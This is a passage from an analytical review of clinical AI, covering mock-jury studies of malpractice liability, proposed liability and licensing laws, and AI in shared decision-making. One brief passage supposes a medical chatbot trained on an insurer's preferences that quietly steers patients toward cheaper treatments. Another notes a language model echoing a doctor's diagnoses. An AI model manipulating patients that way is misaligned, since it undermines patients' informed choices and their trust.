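With so few verdicts, researchers have asked members of the public to judge imaginary cases. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues published the best-known experiment in *NEJM AI* in 2025. In one case a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a scan, and in the other a lung cancer. The researchers randomly assigned 652 people who read the first case, and 682 who read the second, to one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient, by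 answering that the radiologist had not met the duty of care:

| What participants read about AI | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its negative results are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, and 50% of its flags are false alarms | 48.8% | 73.1% |

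More participants sided against the radiologist for the same mistake when an AI tool had flagged the problem. When the tool made the mistake too, participants didn't judge the radiologist significantly more favorably unless they also learned how rarely the tool missed anything.

Bernstein suspects that people often think of AI as "magic" and that error rates remind them it isn't (quoted in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). But participants may have used the error rates as evidence. If a tool that is wrong in only 1% of its negative results also missed the bleed, the bleed was probably hard to see. Testing a much less reliable tool that also missed the bleed would help to separate the two explanations.

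The 50% figure made much less difference in the cancer case. With about 136 people in each group, the fall from 78.7% to 73.1% could easily be due to chance. The figure also shouldn't automatically excuse a radiologist, because a flag that is right half the time is a very good reason to look carefully for something as dangerous as a brain bleed.

In the same team's second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, 282 people read about the same missed bleed, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the flag. Nearly 75% of participants sided against the radiologist who read it once, and 53% against the one who read it twice. The second figure is close to the 56.3%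 who sided against a radiologist working without AI in the first experiment, though the two experiments had different participants.

The second radiologist had read the scan twice and formed an opinion before the AI could influence it. The experiment can't show which of these mattered, because no radiologist read the scan twice after the flag. AJMC (2026) notes that it is also unknown whether a second reading would help when the AI misses the abnormality too.

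*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) is based on these two studies, not a new experiment. It gives the 72.9% and 78.7% figures but not the results without AI, so readers can't tell that most participants would have sided with the patients anyway. The headline is also too broad, because in both experiments the radiologist was wrong and a patient suffered brain damage or died. Neither experiment tested how people judge a doctor who rejects a false alarm from the AI.

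Johns Hopkins researchers argued in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that people blame clinicians more than vendors, health systems or regulators because they see clinicians as controlling the technology. The prescribers whom LaRocco and colleagues surveyed mostly put more responsibility on the organisations, but their views would not determine a jury's verdict.

### The same dose with and without AI's support

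Another pair of experiments covers treatment. In the case that Tobia and colleagues used in 2020, a woman with ovarian cancer came to harm after chemotherapy. Her hospital's AI tool had recommended either the standard dose or one five times as high, and her physician had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision. Tacconelli and colleagues repeated this with US adults in 2023 and added German adults and physicians. Grouping the average ratings by the dose the woman received separates the influence of the AI from that of the unusual treatment:

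| Dose given | AI advice | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German physicians | German adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Standard | Overridden | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| High | Followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| High | Overridden | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, which is impossible on this scale.)

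In 2020, US adults rated either dose 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended it. In 2023, the difference was 0.42 points for both doses. Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the earlier findings, and the pattern did hold, but the effect of the AI's advice was only about a third as large. The two studies excluded different proportions of participants, so the drop may not reflect a change in public opinion.

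The German physicians' ratings matter because German courts rely on medical experts. The physicians rated the high dose 0.76 points higher when the AI had recommended it, so court experts may also judge an override more harshly. For the standard dose, the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The 248 physicians worked at four university hospitals, and most had probably never advised a court.

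Anderson warns that following AI away from standard care can put a doctor in legal jeopardy. The experiments don't confirm this. When the AI recommended five times the usual dose, US adults in 2023 rated accepting and rejecting the advice about equally. However, they didn't hear from an expert witness, and in a real trial the patient's lawyer would very likely call one to testify that the dose was reckless.

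### How far mock juries predict real ones

The differences between groups in these experiments are more useful than the percentages. If 73% of people who read a short summary side with a patient, that doesn't mean the patient has a 73% chance of winning in court. Real jurors hear witnesses from both sides and have to reach a verdict together. The radiologist's lawyer could also show them the scan and explain why the bleed was easy to miss.

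Mock-jury studies have some relevance to cases that never reach trial because, as Tobia and colleagues point out, the likely verdict influences what the parties will settle for. But these studies can't show how often an override harms a patient or how often an injured patient sues. A doctor who is very confident that the AI is wrong may therefore be safer overriding it, even if jurors judge harmful overrides more harshly, since following a bad recommendation can also harm the patient and lead to a lawsuit. The doctor's first concern should be to avoid that harm.

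### Whether liability undermines the right to override

A radiologist may be free to reject an AI tool's flag but know that jurors will judge a missed finding more harshly if the tool had flagged it. Accepting a false flag usually leads only to another scan, and few patients sue over that. The legally safe choice is therefore to agree with the tool, even when the radiologist thinks it is wrong. Baird told Penn State, "If you disagree with AI and you're wrong, this will be used against you." Patients bear the anxiety, discomfort and expense that result when radiologists agree for this reason.

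If a radiologist doubts 100 AI flags for brain bleeds and is right about 98, dismissing them all would miss two bleeds. If both patients sued, and the chance of losing equalled the share of mock jurors who sided with the patient, the radiologist could expect to lose about 1.5 cases, compared with about 1.1 for the same two misses without AI. Most of the pressure to order another scan therefore comes from ordinary malpractice law, although AI adds to it and also produces the flags that someone has to dismiss.

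Ordering the scans might be right, too. Doing 98 unnecessary scans could be justified to catch two brain bleeds, but 98 unnecessary biopsies would not be justified to find two thyroid cancers that would never have caused trouble. Pressure to agree with the AI can also help patients when clinicians reject too much good advice, as the Kenyan clinical officers did. But it discourages every override, including those based on a decisive fact such as a dialysis catheter.

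One remedy would be to protect clinicians from lawsuits over AI, but this could give them less reason to check a tool's advice before following it. An endocrinologist with a full waiting room might stop comparing old scans if accepting every flag were legally safe. Professional pride and the risk of losing a licence would still encourage checking. The mock-jury experiments didn't measure how doctors behave, so they can't show how much care would decline.

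A law that excuses doctors who follow wrong AI advice, but not those who reasonably override correct advice, would give doctors even more reason to agree with the AI to protect themselves. A better rule would protect doctors who check the advice carefully, whether they then follow or override it. The *Nature Health* result suggests that jurors already give doctors some credit for careful checking, though a second reading takes time and could become a formality.

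### Utah's draft

The draft law that Utah published in November 2026 is meant to protect clinicians only from errors they couldn't have caught. According to Nonalgorithmic, neither using AI nor declining to use it would in itself breach the standard of care. If a clinician acted on a wrong output and nothing on display could reasonably have exposed the mistake, courts would presume that the clinician had been careful enough, unless the patient proved that a reasonable provider would have noticed it.

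For example, an endocrinologist would probably lose the presumption's protection if the thyroid tool displayed another patient's name above the scan. The endocrinologist would probably keep that protection if the developer had trained the tool on wrongly labelled images and nothing on the screen suggested a problem. The patient could still sue the hospital or developer, because the presumption doesn't cover either of them.

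This addresses much of the worry about careless checking, but it protects only clinicians who follow wrong advice, with no similar presumption for those who override correct advice. It also protects clinicians most when a tool gives them the least information, since a warning about missing data would make an error easier to detect. Hospitals would at least have a reason to avoid tools that give little information, because they would remain liable for choosing them.

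For tools that act before a clinician reviews the output, the draft treats whoever controls the system as a health care provider whom patients can sue for malpractice. This includes the developer and anyone else with the right or practical ability to run, configure, restrict or switch off the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them without having to work out each one's share of the blame. A company's temporary agreement with the state could not waive malpractice liability.

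The definition of control may be too wide. Nonalgorithmic points out that it could include a hospital that configures a system. Read literally, it might even include a nurse who can switch the system off, and being able to override the tool would then expose the nurse to liability.

### What doctors' groups want

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US physicians' group, wants to move liability away from doctors. In November 2026 it called for laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended when the product injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA would hold hospitals, insurers and vendors responsible for harm caused by tools they required. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance.

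*Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) summarises a more general principle from an October AMA brief, that responsibility should depend on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. Developers would answer for what they build, health systems for where and how they use it, and physicians for the judgement they can meaningfully exercise. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA also objects to vendors' indemnification clauses, which can make a customer cover the vendor's legal costs.

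The AMA's members would benefit from all this, but the principle is sound. A clinic that gives a doctor 30 seconds for each prescription renewal can prevent more errors than the doctor can. The phrase "as intended" is a problem, though, because almost every developer intends doctors to check its tool's output, so a company could argue that any doctor who missed an error had misused the product. The protection also seems to cover only harm from the AI's mistakes, so it would not help a doctor who reasonably overrode correct advice.

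### Licensing the AI provider

The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would license companies to provide care through AI, including AI that diagnoses and prescribes without a person supervising each case. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir, founded the institute. Legislators introduced earlier versions of the bill in Idaho and Iowa in 2026, but neither passed. The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which circulates model bills among state legislators, has also posted a draft, the *Clinical AI Services Act*, that would create the same type of provider.

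According to Nonalgorithmic, the September version of the Cicero bill would give a company a two-year provisional licence, then a full one if its AI performed at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider. If the state didn't decide on the provisional licence within 90 days, the company would receive it automatically, based on its own sworn statement. Any rule that materially restricted what AI providers may do would need approval from two-thirds of an advisory board appointed by the governor.

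The bill would give patients an identifiable, insured company to sue, and that company would have the duties of a provider. But the bill would cap the damages that companies in its trial programme owe for pain and other non-financial harm. The cap would matter most to people with little income to lose, such as retired patients. Each company would have to name a physician as medical director, who would not automatically be liable for the AI's outputs.

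The Cicero Institute argues that defined liability would give investors the certainty they need, and that nurse practitioners and telemedicine also developed through supervised practice. The comparison with nurse practitioners is weak on one point, because the bill lets a company start if the state misses a deadline, and a nurse practitioner does not get a licence that way.

*AI Chatbot Boosts HPV Vaccine Intent–But Effects Fade*, from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, describes a stricter licence. An AI system would have to pass the medical licensing examinations and then treat a set number of patients while clinicians reviewed its cases. It could then, for example, take histories and recommend next steps, but not prescribe without a clinician's approval. The licence would expire after one or two years unless the system qualified for renewal. This would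 provide better evidence of safety before patients relied on the system, but a clinician approving its prescriptions could again be sued for agreeing or disagreeing with it.

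## Patients' autonomy and shared decisions

An endocrinologist can judge a nodule correctly and still recommend the wrong thing for the patient, because patients differ in which outcomes they most want to avoid. In shared decision-making, clinician and patient choose care together from the evidence and the patient's own values. Mishra credits a US presidential commission with popularising the term in 1982, and places shared decision-making between the paternalistic model, in which the doctor decides and expects the patient to comply, and the informed model, in which the doctor supplies the facts and leaves the patient to decide alone. The informed model can be hard on patients who are frightened or have never faced such a choice.

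### Where an output enters the conversation

In the thyroid case, the endocrinologist would first explain that there is a choice to make. The two would then compare a biopsy with another scan in six months or no further checks. The endocrinologist would ask what matters to the patient, who may dread surgery or may lie awake over an unexamined lump. Finally, they would agree on a plan. An AI output can help or hinder at each step:

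| Step | How an output can help | How it can hinder |
|---|---|---|
| Name the choice | A flag prompts a conversation that nobody would otherwise have had | A biopsy order arrives ready to sign, so nobody mentions a choice |
| Compare the options | The tool estimates this patient's own risks | The tool ranks the options by one outcome, or leaves an option out |
| Elicit the patient's values | A questionnaire or chatbot asks about them before the visit | The clinician treats a summary of the answers as the patient's last word |
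| Decide | The tool shows which option fits the stated values | The patient agrees because a computer recommended it |

*A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* (2026) points out that even software with a modest purpose, such as summarising a consultation, can affect which information patients and clinicians see.

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Care* recommends a conversation in which the patient says what matters most before the clinician offers any options. A tool that ranks the options before the visit reverses that order.

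Patients' values matter most when each reasonable option is better in one way and worse in another. There is little to discuss if one antibiotic is better in every respect, and some patients, such as those who are unconscious, can't take part in the decision.

### The hidden-values argument

Watson for Oncology, an IBM system, ranked treatments for individual cancer patients. McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, uses it to argue that AI could bring back paternalism. The argument runs roughly as follows:

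1. Which treatment is best depends partly on what the patient values.
2. Watson ranked treatments for every patient by how long they prolonged life.
3. It did not present this as a value judgement that a patient might reject.
4. A doctor and patient who followed the ranking could therefore act on values the patient did not hold, without noticing.

*Ethics of AI in Medicine* defines paternalism as acting in someone's best interests against that person's expressed preference. Watson doesn't quite fit this definition because nobody overruled an expressed preference, but the patient may never have had the chance to express one. This is still a serious fault, and it is harder to notice than a doctor's open insistence.

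The argument also applies to diagnosis, because a mammogram tool with a fixed cut-off for biopsy applies the same trade-off between missed cancers and needless biopsies to every woman.

A medical AI may reflect the values of someone with a financial interest. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025) reports Harvard researcher Isaac Kohane's view that the most important ethical choices come when people use feedback to train a system how to respond and whose perspective to put first. That perspective could be a physician's, a hospital administrator's or an insurer's. A chatbot trained on an insurer's preferences could steer patients towards cheaper treatments without telling them anything false.

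### Two patients with the same risk

Suppose a well-calibrated tool estimates that two patients each have a 15% chance of their cancer returning after surgery. Chemotherapy would lower that risk. The first patient has small children and would put up with a lot to avoid a recurrence. After talking with her oncologist, she decides she would accept treatment at any risk above 10%. The second is a violinist, and the drug can permanently numb the fingers, so he would want it only if the risk were above 25%. She accepts the treatment and he declines it, and both decisions are reasonable.

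The threshold formula given earlier implies that she values the benefit of treating a cancer that would have returned at nine times the harm of treating one that would not, while he values it at three times that harm. Treating 100 patients who shared her values would do 15 × 9 = 135 units of good and 85 of harm. Treating 100 who shared his would do 15 × 3 = 45 units of good and the same 85 of harm.

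No fixed cut-off suits both patients. A tool that recommends chemotherapy above 12% would recommend it to both, and one with a 20% cut-off would recommend it to neither. If the tool reported only the 15% figure, each patient could apply their own threshold.

The accuracy of the 15% estimate matters more to her than to him. If only 8% of patients with this score have a recurrence, she should also decline, while his decision stays the same. If 30% do, he should change his mind instead. A clinician who knows roughly where a patient's threshold lies can therefore tell which errors in the tool's estimate would change that patient's decision.

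Few patients arrive with a threshold in mind. The oncologist could ask whether the violinist would want the drug at a risk of 5%, then at 40%, and then narrow the range. The violinist's answers may depend on the wording, since a 15% chance of recurrence sounds worse than an 85% chance of staying well. Some patients also have trouble comparing percentages, and others work out what they value only during the conversation.

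### Replies to the argument

McDougall's remedy is "value-flexible" AI, which would take the patient's values as an input and rank the options accordingly. Philosophers who object to fixed cut-offs have suggested collecting those values with a questionnaire, much as financial advisers ask clients how much risk they will accept. But a patient who usually takes risks may want to be cautious about a particular decision. Others will have no clear preference, so the tool will still need a default chosen by someone other than the patient.

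*Clinical AI Needs Visible Value Labels* describes a proposal to test AI tools on cases where the decision depends on values and publish the results on a label. The label might show that a tool usually agrees with most insurers but not with most patients. That would help a hospital choose between products, though an individual patient's preferences may differ from those of most patients.

Mishra replies that the tool doesn't have to be flexible as long as the clinician is. A doctor who knows that a list ranks treatments by survival can ask whether the patient would rather avoid side effects, and reorder the list. Mishra sees no loss of autonomy if the final order matches what a value-flexible tool would have produced. The exceptions are calculations too complex for a doctor to redo, such as matching kidney donors with recipients across many pairs.

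This reply assumes the doctor can reorder the list correctly. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* gives an example in which this is difficult. Alice has cancer and wants to live long enough to meet her unborn granddaughter, so her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her values. But an opaque AI system designed to maximise length of life might recommend palliative care, because it estimates that even chemotherapy would not give her enough time. Bob knows what the system maximises, and it seems to match what Alice wants, but he still can't tell whether to follow the recommendation. He would need to see the estimated survival with each treatment.

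Mishra's reply also assumes that people who see a ranked list first will end up with the same order as people who begin with the patient's values. The experiments described earlier give reason to doubt this, since the form of the advice changed what clinicians chose. Researchers could test the assumption directly by randomly assigning patients to discuss their values before or after seeing the list.

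Clinicians' advice carries hidden values too. A surgeon may recommend an operation partly because surgeons dislike leaving a tumour in place, and may not mention this or even be aware of it. A tool's cut-off is easier to write down and inspect than a surgeon's attitudes. But a patient can ask the surgeon to explain the recommendation, or see another surgeon with different attitudes. If every hospital in a region uses the same tool, a second opinion may reflect the same hidden preference as the first.

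The argument is therefore strongest against tools that give a single recommendation or a ranked list for a choice that depends on values. It is weaker against a tool that reports a probability, because the patient can still decide at what probability to act. However, an estimate of survival alone would leave out what might happen to the violinist's fingers.

### What a clinician must understand to explain an output

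Gundersen and Bærøe (2022), in *The Future Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, derive four duties for doctors from shared decision-making. Doctors must understand how the patient's condition relates to the possible treatments, have good reason to trust their evidence, understand the benefits, harms and trade-offs, and explain all this clearly enough for the patient to take part in the decision. They think an opaque tool can undermine all four duties. A doctor who recommends treatment because of an output nobody can explain is asking for blind trust, which they regard as another form of paternalism.

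Mishra disagrees, arguing that most patients can follow a medical explanation but can't check it. For example, if a doctor tells a patient with anaemia that an ulcer is bleeding too slowly for the blood to be visible, the patient can't tell whether such a small loss could cause anaemia, so the explanation doesn't help them choose a treatment. Knowing the options and their risks does help, and a doctor can describe these even if an opaque tool made the recommendation. Common questionnaires for measuring shared decision-making also include questions about whether the patient understood the options, but not about whether they understood the doctor's reasoning.

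For patients who do want to check, Mishra proposes a statistical explanation that covers how often the tool has been right and how well its training data represent people like them. Mishra admits this may not be enough. Patients can value information that wouldn't change their decision. For example, someone may want to know that an operation will leave a scar but would have it anyway. Researchers would have to ask patients whether they feel the same way about medical reasons.

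Mishra has the better argument about what a patient needs to know to choose. The endocrinologist could say that of 100 people with a nodule like this one and a flag from this tool, about 19 have cancer, that the nodule looks like a cyst on the scan, and that a biopsy would probably settle the question. To say this, the doctor needs to know the tool's error rates and what it didn't take into account, but not how its internal calculations work. But Gundersen and Bærøe are right that a doctor who lacks those facts can't fulfil the third and fourth duties, and doctors often lack them.

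Gundersen and Bærøe also reject the view that AI outputs are ordinary medical evidence, which doctors can use responsibly without helping to design the tool. They prefer collaboration between doctors and developers for most tools, and broad public debate about any that would change the conditions of shared decision-making altogether. Mishra suggests that developers also consult patients directly and publish the questions and answers, since developers know things about a model's structure and testing that doctors and patients can't easily find out.

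### Patients with several long-term conditions

Values matter especially when treating one illness may make another worse. For *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI to Support*, Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 British general practitioners, nurses, pharmacists and geriatricians about patients in this situation. Most discussed Janet, an imaginary patient with several physical illnesses who needed an antidepressant. They first explained how they would choose one, then considered using an AI tool that compared the options.

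All 20 expected such a tool to handle many factors at once, and all 20 worried about its effect on their relationship with patients. Sixteen insisted that an experienced clinician and an informed patient oversee any decision. Nine would trust a recommendation more if it came with reasons. One general practitioner wanted to see Janet's risk of bleeding on one drug compared with the weight gain or higher blood pressure that another might cause, because discussing such trade-offs is "what shared decision making is". Others feared that too many comparisons would overwhelm her.

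Eleven of the 20 participants said they would be comfortable trusting the tool if it suggested something familiar. However, a familiar drug may be wrong for a patient with unusual priorities. Eighteen participants had little or no experience of AI in health care, so their answers are mostly expectations.

### The Shared CAIRE study

*Avoiding the AI 'Off-Switch'* (Lawton, Porter and Habli, 2025) reports a British study, Shared CAIRE, that observed consultations instead of asking about imaginary ones. Twenty-one doctors each handled three cases, with actors playing most of the patients. Depending on their specialty, the doctors had to decide whether to start insulin or whether to advise a caesarean section. The researchers had written the AI tool's outputs in advance. In each specialty, one of the three outputs contradicted clinical guidance, and another oversimplified an ambiguous case and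 presented only one of the possible treatments.

The study compared ordinary consultations with five ways of using AI. The tool could give a recommendation, information such as risk figures, or both. It could also talk to the patient first and pass the conversation to the doctor, or agree on a decision with the patient for the doctor to approve or reject. In the last arrangement, every doctor chose to see the patient rather than simply approve the decision.

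Doctors generally preferred information without a recommendation. Several said the recommendations ignored what the patient cared about, such as a traumatic earlier birth. Disagreeing with the tool also unsettled them. One said it "made me second guess myself quite a lot", and another felt guilty for perhaps not knowing enough, while still thinking the tool was wrong. But in a survey of 929 British doctors that Lawton and colleagues cite, 54% said they would be confident in ignoring a recommendation they disagreed with, though this may feel easier in a survey than with a patient in the room.

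Patients' representatives disliked such disagreements too. One said that a machine contradicting the doctor would make them "lose confidence all round".

Lawton and colleagues recommend that AI tools supply only information until the law on defective products changes, so that doctors don't bear all the liability for bad recommendations. The doctors' preference supports this, but is weak evidence about the quality of decisions. In the sepsis experiment described earlier, physicians who saw a single recommendation chose better than those who saw a list of treatments to avoid. Shared CAIRE divided 21 doctors among six arrangements, too few to show which led to the best care.

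### Trials of AI decision aids

A decision aid helps patients compare options and think about what matters to them. In *Comparison of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Patient Decision Aid vs Educational Material*, Jayakumar, Moore and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 129 adults with knee osteoarthritis who were considering a knee replacement to an AI-based aid or to educational material alone. Patients with the aid made better decisions, took a larger part in them, were more satisfied and had better knee function afterwards. All these differences were statistically significant.

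The trial is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the AI predictions caused the improvement. *Shared decision making using digital twins in knee osteoarthritis care* describes a similar aid that combines education, an exercise about preferences, and predictions of the patient's own benefits and risks. Its trial also compared the aid with education alone. A patient who has just thought about whether pain or time off work matters more may have a better conversation with the surgeon even without a prediction. To measure what the AI adds, researchers would need a third group that received the education and the exercise but no predictions.

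A good decision aid helps patients understand their options and choose one that fits their goals. The number of patients who choose surgery is a poor measure of this, because a good aid might lead a patient in severe pain to have the operation and another with mild pain to wait, leaving the total unchanged.

Evidence beyond knee surgery is limited. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* cites a systematic review of 39 publications on using AI to plan care with patients. The publications were too varied to combine into one estimate of effect. In a second review, of 26 studies of opinions about AI decision aids, patients often found the aids clear and useful, while clinicians worried about outdated information and missing risk factors.

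### Whether patients must be told

In Shared CAIRE, doctors did not mention the AI tool in 41 of 53 consultations (77%) with actors playing patients. Lawton and colleagues report disclosure rates of 80% for diabetes and 72% for obstetrics, but their counts show that these are the rates of non-disclosure, so the true disclosure rates were 20% and 28%. Some of the 53 consultations also seem to have taken place without AI, so the disclosure rate in consultations with AI was probably slightly higher.

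Most of the actors didn't mind, but for major decisions, some wanted to be told. One wondered what else the doctor had left out. Real patients might mind more, because an actor doesn't have to live with the decision.

Lawton and colleagues recommend letting clinicians decide whether to disclose AI use, with guidance from regulators and hospitals. They point out that doctors already use many risk calculators without mentioning them, and that patients could worry if they hear that the doctor and the AI disagreed. But they want hospitals to name critical decisions for which clinicians must disclose AI use, whether or not they agree with the output.

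That last condition is important because doctors who can choose whether to mention the tool may do so mainly when it agrees with them. One obstetrician decided not to mention that the tool had suggested a vaginal birth because the suggestion went against her clinical judgement. Doctors who did mention the tool often found it helpful because it supported what they were saying. If most doctors behaved this way, patients would overestimate how often AI agrees with their doctor.

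A clinician could instead ask whether the output, given its proper weight, might change what this patient would choose. In the thyroid case, the flag raised the chance of cancer from 5% to about 19%. A patient who would want a biopsy at a 10% chance needs to know that, even though the endocrinologist still thinks the nodule is probably a cyst. If harmless bright spots fully explain the flag, the chance stays at 5% and there is much less reason to mention it. Some patients will want to know about the AI anyway, and a clinician who is asked directly should answer truthfully.

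According to Lawton and colleagues, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires disclosure only for decisions based solely on automated processing, which excludes most decision support. But the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, suggests that a decision still counts as solely automated if the clinician approves it without properly considering it. By that reasoning, a clinic that gives a doctor 30 seconds to approve each prescription renewal might have to tell its patients about the AI.

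### Whether patients may refuse AI

The GDPR also gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, but not a general right to a doctor who works without AI. Mishra cites Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm, who ask whether patients should have a right to refuse AI diagnosis and treatment planning if AI systems can't properly consider patients' preferences and interests.

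A patient who refuses medical AI could mean several things. One might want a person to make the final decision, which most hospitals already promise. Another might want the doctor to form an opinion without seeing any AI output. This is possible only if the patient asks before the doctor sees the output, because the doctor can't forget it afterwards. A third might want no AI used anywhere in their care, which would be very hard to arrange in a hospital whose software calculates a sepsis score for every patient every 15 minutes.

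Refusing an AI tool can also be risky, because a patient may get a worse diagnosis if the tool is more accurate than the available doctor. Doctors should tell patients this. But competent adults may refuse a useful blood test, and refusing a useful AI tool seems no different as long as it doesn't endanger anyone else. In practice, patients can't refuse a tool they don't know about. Lawton and colleagues suggest that hospitals announce publicly that they may use AI, give patients somewhere to send questions, and state clearly when patients have a right to know. A general notice would at least let patients who object raise the matter before their appointment.

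### When the patient brings a chatbot's answer

Patients can now get AI advice without a clinician. *Integrating Generative AI Into Patient-Centered Clinical Decision Support* (Dullabh, Zott and colleagues, 2026) describes how chatbots can explain medical information in plain words and prepare patients to take part in decisions. In a study it cites, patients considering knee replacement saw generative AI as one more source of information about their own risks. But early evidence suggests that patients mistake a confident tone for accuracy, which makes them more likely to follow incomplete or wrong advice. Similarly, fluent explanations led lay people to follow wrong diagnoses more often in the 2025 skin experiment by Xu and colleagues.

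A chatbot may also repeat the patient's own fears. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, when a language model read a doctor's diagnoses before making its own list, it tended to include them. A patient who asks "Could this lump be cancer?" may get a longer discussion of cancer than one who pastes in the scan report and asks what it means. Dullabh and colleagues mention the concern that personalised AI could create "echo chambers" that reinforce what people already believe.

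Suppose the thyroid patient arrives with a chatbot's answer recommending an immediate biopsy, while the endocrinologist advises another scan in six months. Reading what the patient typed, as well as the reply, would help the endocrinologist. The patient may have entered only the words "highly suspicious" and no scan, in which case the endocrinologist can explain what information the chatbot lacked. Or the patient may have mentioned something they never told the doctor, such as a parent's thyroid cancer. The endocrinologist should then revise the estimate, whatever the source.

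If the chatbot and the endocrinologist had the same facts, their disagreement may be about values. The chatbot's advice may rest on the assumption that any chance of cancer justifies a biopsy, and the endocrinologist's on the assumption that a slow-growing cancer can safely wait for another scan. Nobody has asked the patient, who may have consulted the chatbot because no one else had time to discuss the decision. If the biopsy is an acceptable option, the patient may reasonably choose it. The endocrinologist doesn't have to provide a treatment that would do more harm than good just because a chatbot recommended it, but does owe the patient an explanation.

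The clinician's reply may also come from AI. Dullabh and colleagues cite a study in which primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained errors. More than half of the physicians failed to correct all the errors, and 35% to 45% sent faulty drafts unedited. A patient who writes to the clinic to check a chatbot's advice could therefore get another AI answer under a doctor's name and mistake it for independent confirmation.
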